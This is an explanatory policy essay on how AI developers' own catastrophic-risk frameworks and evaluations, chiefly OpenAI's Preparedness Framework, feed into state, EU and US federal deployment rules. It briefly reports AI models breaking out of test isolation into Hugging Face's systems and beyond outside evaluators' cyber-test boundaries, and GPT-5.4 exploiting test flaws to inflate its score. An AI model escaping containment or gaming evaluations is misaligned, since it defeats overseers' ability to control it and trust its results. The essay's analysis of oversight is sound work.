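# Developers' own catastrophic-risk categories and tests as a basis for public AI deployment rules

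## How a developer decides that a model is safe enough to release

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, test new models before release to see whether they could help cause a catastrophe, for example by guiding a novice through making a biological weapon or by breaking into well-protected computer systems on their own. Several of these companies publish a *developer framework*, a document that lists the severe risks they test for and commits them to certain steps when a model reaches a stated limit. Companies began writing these frameworks voluntarily in 2023, and governments have since begun to build on them. A *deployment rule* is a public rule or official decision on whether, when and how a company may release or use a model. How far such rules can rely on developers' own choices depends on what those choices are, including the ones that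 a table of test scores doesn't show.

A framework sets out how a company gets from a list of dangers to a decision about a product. The company starts with a *risk taxonomy*, which lists the only risk categories it will examine. Its *severity scale* defines how much harm counts as catastrophic, often in deaths or dollars. For each category, the company picks a *capability threshold*, the level of ability at which it must strengthen its safeguards or halt. It then tests the model. If the model has reached the threshold, the company adds safeguards, writes a *risk report* with its argument and evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, and asks its leadership for a decision.

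OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has all of these parts. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, still appears to be in force in December 2026. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised to "evolve" the document, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described a rewrite already under way. But two weeks later OpenAI judged its new model, GPT-6 Astra, against cybersecurity thresholds worded almost exactly like those in version 2, and it does not seem to have published a new version since.

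### From a list of risks to a release

OpenAI tracks three categories of risk: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research, including research on the system itself. A risk must meet five criteria to be tracked. The harm must be severe and have a plausible causal path, and tests must be able to measure the relevant ability. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of about 2021. Finally, it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI also studies five research categories, including nuclear weapons and sandbagging (a model's underperforming in tests), but has not set High and Critical thresholds for them. Version 2 of the framework dropped persuasion, which OpenAI now handles through its usage policies.

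The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI's framework covers only specific, named and measurable dangers. The objection has some force, because whether anyone can measure an ability depends on the state of testing, and being hard to test for doesn't make a harm smaller. But a threshold that nobody can test for would never trigger anything, and the framework's research categories at least keep some of the unmeasured risks under consideration.

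OpenAI defines harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. No test measures deaths, so staff apply this definition before testing, when they write a *threat model*, an account of who might use an AI system to do what, and with what result. If the worst outcome in the threat model is not severe by this definition, the company sets no threshold for it.

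Each category has two thresholds. A model is at the High level if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by existing routes, and at the Critical level if it opens an unprecedented route to such harm. In cybersecurity, for example, a High model can automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. A Critical model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a goal. OpenAI does not quantify "many" or "reasonably". It must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and during development for a Critical one.

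Developers use test scores to help judge whether a model fits these phrases. OpenAI runs automated tests and sets an "indicative threshold" for each one beforehand, a score that suggests the model may have reached the level in question. It can follow them with "deep dives" such as laboratory studies or expert attacks on the model. The results depend heavily on the *test conditions* (the model version, tools, time, prompts and safeguards) and on *elicitation*, the effort testers make to draw out the model's best performance. OpenAI aims to test at the highest settings, with the best available supporting software and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. It treats any result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

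A biology test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, gives an idea of how much room remains for the developer's judgment. The test has 60 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge, and its indicative threshold is 80%, the experts' consensus score. Astra scored 63.33%, but it had refused many of the questions. OpenAI counts refusals as correct to avoid underestimating a model that could have answered, and this raised the score to 90%, above the threshold. Astra passed the indicative threshold on three of the four tests for High biological capability, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. It was also considering whether to retire two of those three tests because models may have become too capable for them to be useful. For the Critical level, OpenAI introduced three new tests. It acknowledged that their thresholds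 were difficult to set, and chose provisional ones after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the framework contains hardly any of this. The scores go into a Capabilities Report, and the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders, decides whether the model has reached a threshold based on "holistic judgment" rather than on the scores alone.

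If it has, staff prepare a Safeguards Report, which together with the Capabilities Report makes up OpenAI's version of a risk report. They list how the harm could still occur, whether through a malicious user or through a misaligned model, one that takes harmful actions nobody asked for. They then match each possibility with safeguards, give evidence of how well those work and assess the remaining risk. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI again gives no figure. OpenAI may lower its requirements if it can confirm that a competitor has released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that it announces the change, stays more protective than the competitor and does not meaningfully add to the overall risk.

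The advisory group then makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a person he designates decides. The same leadership appoints the group's members, can act without the group, and controls the resources for carrying out the framework. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains.

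OpenAI applied the least finished part of its framework to Astra. In Version 2, it set no safeguard standard for Critical models. It committed to halting further development until it had specified one, and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August 2026 that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded on 1 September that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity and that the model's safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI released Astra two days later without issuing a new version of the framework.

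In the meantime, OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after models under test broke out of their isolation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also delayed its largest training run until 28 August, while smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. OpenAI decided what safeguards were good enough for a Critical model while it had one waiting for release, and outsiders had no earlier published standard to hold it to. The safeguards may well be good even so. In tests with prompts designed to get round the model's training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

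### An invented model and nine judgements

Suppose a company with this type of framework has trained a model, Heron, that is good at programming and knows a lot of virology. The company has to make at least nine judgements before it can release Heron.

1. *Which risks to list.* The company lists biology and cybersecurity. It does not list mass manipulation of opinion, so nobody tests Heron for that.
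2. *How much harm counts.* Its scale starts at 1,000 deaths. One employee describes an attack with a known toxin that would kill about 200 people. The company sets no threshold for it. With a scale that started at 50 deaths, it would have had to.
3. *Where the threshold lies.* The company chooses "meaningful help to a novice". Help compared with what? Next to the search engines of 2021 Heron is a great help, and next to the rival models already on sale it adds little. The company picks 2021.
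4. *Whether Heron needs testing at all.* Heron began as an update of an older model that passed. The company decides that it has changed enough to count as new.
5. *How to test.* Staff write 100 laboratory questions and set the indicative threshold at 60. Heron answers 52 correctly and refuses 12.
6. *How to read the score.* If refusals count as wrong answers, Heron is below the threshold with 52. If they count as right, it is above it with 64. The company takes the higher figure and treats Heron as dangerous in biology.
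7. *Which safeguards suffice.* Engineers add a filter. Hired testers attack it 1,000 times and get through three times, so a patient attacker would need some 330 attempts on average. The company decides to ban accounts after ten suspicious requests and considers that enough.
8. *What to write down, and for whom.* The internal risk report includes the three successful attacks. The public version leaves them out, for an obvious reason, and also leaves out how many hours the testers had, for which the reason is less obvious.
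9. *Whether to release.* The safety committee asks for another month of testing. The chief executive, with a competitor's launch a week away, releases Heron to vetted customers at once and to everybody else a month later.

A sensible person could defend nearly all of these choices, but an outsider could catch some bad ones more easily than others. An outsider can try to reproduce the score of 52. The missing category has no score to check, and the toxin that fell below the severity scale is recorded, at best, in an internal memo. Rigour at a later step also cannot make up for an omission at an earlier one, since even an excellent virology test provides no information about manipulation.

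### Four things a government could borrow

"Relying on" a developer's framework could mean that a government adopts the developer's categories, its limits (the severity scale and the capability thresholds), its test conditions or its results.

A government can adopt a company's risk categories but choose a different severity threshold. It might agree that biology and cybersecurity are the right areas to examine, for example, but consider 1,000 deaths far too high a threshold. OpenAI itself uses different thresholds for overlapping work. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which sets out how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union, overlaps in some areas with its separate Preparedness Framework. But according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the newer document covers single incidents that could cause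 more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage.

A government can just as easily separate a developer's limits from its test conditions. It could accept "meaningful help to a novice" as the limit but reject the 100 questions as a way of testing for it, perhaps because it wants to watch actual novices in a laboratory. Or it could approve of the questions, the model version and the time allowed, but have its own staff run the test instead of using the company's result.

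A regulator can accept a company's test result as an honest record without accepting anything else. It can believe that Heron scored 52 but reject the company's limit and hold that any model above 50 should stay off the market. It can also believe the score but think the test was too easy or too short. To accept the 52 as evidence of safety, however, the regulator must also trust that the test conditions allowed the score to measure everything Heron can do.

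### Who runs the test

Regardless of whose test it is, the developer's own staff may carry it out, or the developer may hire or invite an evaluator. The tester may also be a body that the developer does not choose, such as a public institute with a legal right to test or a firm that a regulator assigns.

An *outside evaluator* is any person or organisation not employed by the developer that tests a model or reviews the developer's claims. The term covers both firms the developer invites and firms assigned to it, so calling an evaluator "outside" does not show how it was chosen. An organisation that only supplies material for a test is not an evaluator. For example, the research group SecureBio provided 322 virology questions for the Astra assessment, but OpenAI gave them to the model and adjusted the score for refusals.

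Under the Preparedness Framework, outsiders test a model's capabilities only if OpenAI decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". The advisory group may also ask independent experts for an opinion. Both forms of review are at OpenAI's discretion, but OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls for stronger public institutions to conduct evaluations before release.

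If a public institute can test only the models that companies offer it, on terms they agree to, the developer is still choosing its evaluator. Some governments may instead use an *independent verification organization* (IVO), a private body that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems. If the developer may pick from a list of licensed IVOs, it still chooses its evaluator, though only from candidates the government has vetted.

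Outside work also varies in depth. In an *audit*, an outsider uses non-public information to check a developer's claims and practices against stated criteria. In an *embedded evaluation*, the outsider works inside the company, with access to internal staff, data or models. Either contract may give the developer a *redaction right*, which lets it remove non-public information from the evaluator's report before publication.

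Any of the three kinds of evaluator can use existing or new questions and thresholds. A regulator could give Heron's 100 questions to a laboratory it chose, keep the company's threshold of 60 and ignore the company's score. It could also write new questions, set a new threshold and let the company's staff run the test.

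## Where public rules already rely on developers' frameworks and tests

A government that builds on a developer's framework can make the company's own promises legally binding. A company that has pledged to halt work at a certain capability threshold would then break the law by continuing. A government can also set a public limit, a level of danger that no model may exceed, whatever its developer has promised. This limit applies even to a company that has promised little, while a law that only enforces promises would barely constrain that company.

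American states have so far mostly enforced developers' own promises. The European Union names some of the risks itself and can remove a model from the market, but it lets each company propose how much risk is acceptable. The US federal government relies on voluntary arrangements, one of which has a classified threshold. Congress is considering a bill that would go further.

### Three state laws

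California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, places its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using over 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must write, publish and follow a framework. The legislature wrote its own definition of catastrophic risk, which covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. To meet the definition, the risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

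The developer of Heron, the invented model with virology skills, would therefore have to address the toxin attack that would kill 200 people, at least in the framework it publishes for California. But it could continue to leave out mass manipulation, which is not in the statute.

The company sets its own capability thresholds. Its framework must describe how it defines them, how it tests for them and how it uses outsiders to assess risks and safeguards. The law does not require any particular outside test. By the time it releases a new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. It may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it describes and justifies the cuts. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models.

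The state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation, but no official can stop a release under the act. How much the Attorney General can enforce depends on how the company worded its promises. A pledge to ban every account after ten suspicious requests is much easier to check than a pledge to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, in OpenAI's phrase. A company may also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

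New York's RAISE Act started out stricter. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 set a public but vague limit by forbidding developers to release a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators had agreed to amend it. The amended version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the ban and follows California's approach. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

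Illinois has gone further than either state by requiring outside audits. Its SB 315, which became law in July 2026, resembles the other two laws in its general design, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). From 2028, large developers must have their catastrophic risk assessments audited each year by an independent third party who is a qualified professional, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026).

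The words "independent third party" don't by themselves exclude a firm that the company picks and pays, as companies ordinarily do with their financial auditors. Such an auditor could still find things that a published framework conceals. For example, if Heron's auditor had access to the internal risk report, it could discover the three successful attacks on the filter that were left out of the public version. The audit's criteria would determine whether it could also object that the company had set its threshold too high.

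California has also created a scheme for designating evaluators, SB 813, but developers do not have to use them.

The federal government may still override some of these state rules. Pillsbury (2026) reported that a bipartisan discussion draft of June 2026 would temporarily preempt certain state AI laws, and Kalkar and colleagues still list it as a proposal. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists among the president's achievements a December 2025 executive order against the "inconsistent and costly compliance regime" of differing state laws. However, an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and California's remains in force.

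### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must test these models with state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026.

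The act gives little detail on how to do all this. The detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which independent experts drafted with contributions from companies, researchers and civil society. Signing it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it must show by other means that it complies with the act.

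The safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. If Heron's developer signed, it would have to add manipulation to its list and also look for other systemic risks, including those to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

The Code lists the risks publicly, but each signatory writes its own acceptance criteria for them. It normally defines measurable tiers of capability, explains which tiers are acceptable and with what safeguards, and leaves a margin for error. It may develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable by these criteria. The signatory must then justify the criteria to the Commission's AI Office, which receives the framework and a report on each model. A company that picked a very lenient tier would have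 to defend it to a regulator, which it would not have to do in California.

Of the rules already in force, the Code also comes closest to making outside testing standard. In addition to running its own tests, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk. It can skip this outside testing if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks are already known to be acceptable, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days. In the second case, it must take the added uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

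The developer makes the first judgement on whether either exception applies. It compares the new model with the old one, much as Heron's developer decided whether an updated model had changed enough to count as new, and it runs the search for evaluators. The AI Office can question the reasoning, but it may not see the model report until the model is about to go on sale. Under the Code, the developer need only publish summaries, and only where these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. It may also remove sensitive material.

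The Commission's powers do not depend on the Code. It can demand access to a model to evaluate it, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. Where necessary, it can require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers do not need permission to launch a model, so the Commission will often act after a release. It can overrule a company even if the company has fully followed its own framework.

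### Federal testing by consent

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tests models under voluntary agreements. It signed the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. Those agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release. In May 2026, Google and Microsoft also agreed to give the federal government access to their models for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*.

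Under such an agreement, government scientists can choose their own questions, but they need the developer's consent for access and cannot block the release.

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a more formal system for cyber risk, after Anthropic announced in April that its new model Mythos had formidable hacking abilities. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, federal agencies had until 1 August to develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The National Security Agency (NSA) administers the benchmarks. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before deployment.

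Public officials rather than developers set this threshold, but it is a weak limit because a model that reaches it only qualifies for a voluntary review. A participating developer gives the government up to 30 days of access before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", who get it early to strengthen their defences. According to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft from May allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14. Trump refused to sign an earlier version on 21 May. He told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*.

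The administration reportedly completed the review framework in early August but did not publish it. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organisations asked the president on 9 September to release it. The signatories ranged from the free-market group Americans for Prosperity to the left-leaning Center for American Progress. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts, but wanted to see the framework's standards, requirements and structure. They also worried that sharing the document only with the largest companies would put smaller ones at a disadvantage. Because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell how much weight officials give to a developer's own tests, or what they expect of a company whose model shows alarming capabilities in the government's tests.

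Some critics doubt that the system is voluntary. The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government has introduced one in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said publicly that the government had requested this. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch.

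The export controls are a separate legal power, so the Anthropic case doesn't prove that the review framework can block a model. The GPT-5.6 case is better evidence for the critics' view. OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a competitor when it delayed a planned open launch by about twelve days at officials' request. Officials can have this kind of power even if no rule describes it, but a company cannot know in advance what would satisfy them, and the public cannot check whether they use the power evenly.

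### The White House Accord

Nearly four months after the order, the administration put its name to an agreement that relies on developers much more heavily. On 29 September 2026 Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new official term for AI. The text, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length, commits each company to "four layers of controls and audits":

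1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". They must also ensure that models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
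4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everybody involved and oversees the repairs.

The phrase "operating as intended" limits what the auditor has to examine, because the company decides what is intended. Suppose Heron's developer built its filter to stop 99% of attacks. The filter stopped 997 out of 1,000, so the auditor could report that it worked as intended. The auditor would not have to judge whether three successful attacks in 1,000 is too many, unless the company widened the brief. The four layers also include no capability threshold, no duty to publish the auditor's findings and no role for the government in a release.

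Mascellino (2026) noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) described the accord as formalising self-regulation as Washington's response to a run of safety failures. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

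The accord commits all six companies, at least morally, to an outside check that federal law does not require. If a company dropped its auditor, journalists and legislators could point out that it had signed, but a court could not act on the accord alone.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan House bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would enforce companies' promises and add a public limit. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

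The bill's definition of catastrophic risk closely follows California's. A large developer would write and publish its own framework and choose its own capability thresholds, subject to minimum requirements from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Once a year it would hire a third party to check whether it had complied with the framework. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result, but the developer would still choose and pay the auditor. The auditor would have a right of access to unredacted documents, staff and systems, although the developer could restrict note-taking or require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises.

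The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to retain an IVO licensed by the Under Secretary. The compliance auditor checks only whether a company does what it promised, while the IVO would judge whether those promises are adequate. If Heron's developer promised to ban accounts after ten suspicious requests, the auditor would check whether it did so, and the IVO would judge whether ten was too many.

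The IVO would measure the company against a standard in the bill itself. Safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. This public limit is unusual because it allows more risk when a model's expected benefits are greater. For example, a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage has an expected loss of $10 billion. On a simple reading of the standard, it would pass with expected benefits of $11 billion but fail with $9 billion. No test measures expected losses or benefits precisely, so the result would depend heavily on the IVO's methods, which the Under Secretary must approve before granting a licence.

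At least every six months, the IVO would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so that the developer could not bargain over the findings before an official saw them. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would have seven more days to give an opinion on whether the fixes were adequate. The developer would publish a redacted version of the report, and the Under Secretary could review redactions that another official considered excessive.

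An IVO would also have a strong reason to report bad news. It would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer then failed to carry out. But it would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except in cases of wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

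Even so, the IVO could not stop a release. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, with or without a referral. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it.

The limit is weaker than it seems for dangers that are serious but not imminent. For this part of the system, the bill sets fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for failing to hire an IVO, give it access, respond to it or publish its reports, and for misleading the government. These fines do not cover failing the test of benefits against risks itself. The Under Secretary could write rules on when a developer must take corrective action, and much of the bill's strength would depend on those rules.

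### Who decides what

In the table, "limit" means the capability threshold or the level of remaining risk at which a company must act. The severity of harm that counts as catastrophic is part of the risk categories.

| Instrument and status | Who writes the risk categories | Who sets the limit | Who tests or checks | Who publishes | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Legislature | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
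| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Legislature | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Legislature | Developer | Developer, with an annual independent audit | Developer | Developer |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (in force; signing the Code is voluntary) | The Code names four; developers add others | Developer, under the Commission's supervision | Developer and, with exceptions, outside evaluators; the Commission may also test | Developer, in summary | Developer or Commission |
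| CAISI agreements (voluntary) | CAISI, for its own tests | Developer | CAISI, alongside the developer | No general duty | Developer |
| Order of 2 June 2026 (voluntary; framework unpublished in September) | President, for cyber capabilities only | NSA and other agencies, in secret | NSA | No public results | Developer, though the government has used export controls and requests |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Signatories | Each company | Company, with an outside auditor of its controls | No duty in the four layers | Company |
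| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Congress | Developer sets thresholds; Congress sets the balance of benefit and risk | Developer, an annual auditor and, for the largest companies, an IVO | Developer, with redactions | Developer, or the Secretary of Commerce if the danger is imminent |

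## The case for relying on the developer's own framework

Under most of these instruments, the developer sets its own limit and runs the first tests. AI companies and the supporters of California's law have made several arguments for this arrangement. Each supports relying on only some parts of a framework, so a government could accept them all and still reject OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

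### Knowledge of the model

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), it wrote that internal teams "possess deep knowledge of their systems and development processes", and that outside assessments can add to a company's own safety work but cannot replace it. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A test score depends on how the testers set up the model as well as on the model itself.
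2. The people who built the model know best which set-up brings out its full ability.
3. A regulator that ignores what they know will therefore tend to underestimate the model.

The evidence for the first premise is strong. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, in which models attacked simulated computer networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI's own GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking tasks when the software around it condensed earlier steps and kept the relevant details, so a tester who left out that feature would have got a misleadingly low score.

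The second premise is weaker, because outsiders also learn about test set-up. A public institute measured the effect of the larger budget. METR, an independent evaluator, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting flaws in the tests, and the estimate fell to about six hours when those successes were excluded. The Forum itself accepts that developers may lack the necessary expertise in classified or highly specialised fields.

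A developer's knowledge of its model is a good reason to borrow its test conditions and ask for its data. Suppose Heron's engineers know that the model answers laboratory questions better when it can keep notes. A regulator that tests it without notes might record a score of 40 instead of 52. But knowing about the notes doesn't help anyone decide whether the score limit should be 60, or whether a model that could help kill 200 people should be on the market. Those decisions depend on how much risk the public should bear, and the engineers have no special authority on that.

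A law that borrows a developer's test can also let the developer set the legal limit. If a model is legally dangerous once it scores 60 on the developer's questions, the developer can relax the law by writing harder questions. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, argued that whoever writes the benchmark for AI self-improvement "defines what counts as dangerous". She would still let industry contribute its expertise, but with published methods, independent validation and a public body as the final author.

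### Computing power and secure facilities

OpenAI also argues on more practical grounds that the developer must run some tests itself, because few outsiders have the computing power and technical skill they need. Its example in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) is gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain. To estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it, OpenAI retrained the model to be as harmful as possible in areas such as biology and hacking. It then asked outside assessors to review its methods and results over several weeks instead of repeating the work. OpenAI changed the experiment in response to their comments and published its reasons for rejecting some of their recommendations.

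This supports accepting the developer's results on expensive tests. It doesn't show that the developer should choose which tests to run, since an outsider could direct an experiment on the company's machines. It also applies to only a minority of tests, because most evaluations involve running a model without retraining it, which Khan describes as comparatively cheap. She expects a government to find it harder to hire experts than to obtain computing power.

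The claim that developers have safer facilities is weaker still. OpenAI (2026) reported that models went beyond the intended boundaries of cyber tests at two outside evaluators in the summer of 2026. But models had also broken out of OpenAI's own tests and into Hugging Face's systems. Keeping work in house does mean fewer people handle sensitive material. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) weigh this advantage against greater doubts about the reviewers' independence.

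### Speed

In *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), Anthropic argued that rigid government standards would be "especially counterproductive" because evaluation methods "become outdated within months". If that is true and a legislature needs years to amend a law, a law that prescribes particular tests will soon require outdated ones. A developer can replace a test as soon as its staff have a better one.

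Supporters of SB 53 valued it partly for this reason. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, praised its "adaptability and flexible framework" in a statement that Tech Policy Press quoted. OpenAI's experience with Astra supports the concern that tests become outdated, since the company was already considering whether to retire two of its biology tests.

The argument is strongest for test conditions. It has some force for risk categories too, because a company can add a newly discovered danger to its list within days. It has almost none for the severity scale, because fifty deaths will be as bad in 2028 as they are now. Capability thresholds fall in between. A threshold such as "meaningful help to a novice" should last longer than any list of test questions, but what a novice can do without AI will change.

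A company can revise its framework faster than a legislature can amend a law, but an agency with the power to write technical rules can also move much faster than a legislature. Anthropic asked for regulators to have such a power when it endorsed SB 53. A company can also loosen its rules as quickly as it can tighten them.

SB 53 did not cover the 2026 hack by OpenAI's models, and its author, state senator Scott Wiener, called that a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The gap may be due more to legislative bargaining than to AI advancing faster than the law. A California Assembly analysis of the bill's late amendments lists one that limited some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm.

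### Secrecy

A published test question about virology can teach an attacker something, and it can spoil the test because later models may train on the answer. People who know how a safety filter works can also get around it more easily. Some test material must therefore stay secret, and the Frontier Model Forum recommends that outside assessors receive "only the minimum information necessary".

This is a sound reason not to publish certain test conditions, but it doesn't justify having the developer write them, because governments can keep secrets too. The NSA already keeps its cyber threshold secret. Governments also hold some of the most useful secrets. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), its blueprint for a federal law, lists access to classified intelligence among the capabilities that "no private company can replicate".

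### Promises that a court can enforce

SB 53's defenders have an argument that doesn't depend on developers' knowing best:

1. A company that publishes a framework makes specific promises.
2. A court can judge whether the company kept a specific promise without deciding how safe AI ought to be.
3. A state can therefore hold companies to account now, before anyone has agreed on public standards.

Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) write in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that companies can flesh out SB 53's requirements as best practices develop. Singer was a lead writer of the expert report the law draws on.

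Anthropic also raised competition when it endorsed the bill in September 2025, warning that companies "could face growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". A company that wants to be careful has less to fear from a legal duty if its rivals have the same one. Anthropic later wrote that the law ensures existing commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later".

This argument gives the best reason to use a developer's limits. It treats them as a minimum for the company that wrote them, so they need not be right for the public. Heron's developer allows ten suspicious requests before it bans an account. Ten may be far too many, but the state could still fine the developer for ignoring the eleventh.

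The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation set out the main objections in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). A company could lawfully publish a framework saying that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks, or later abandon a stricter one. The state also has no systematic way to discover broken promises, so it must wait for journalists, whistleblowers or the Attorney General's own suspicions. Supporters described the law's approach as "trust but verify", but legislators removed a requirement for outside audits before passing it.

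Few companies would publish a framework as empty as the group's example, if only because customers and journalists would read it. Vagueness is a likelier problem, because the law gives companies a reason for it. A cautious lawyer at Heron's developer, for example, would replace "ten suspicious requests" with "repeated suspicious requests".

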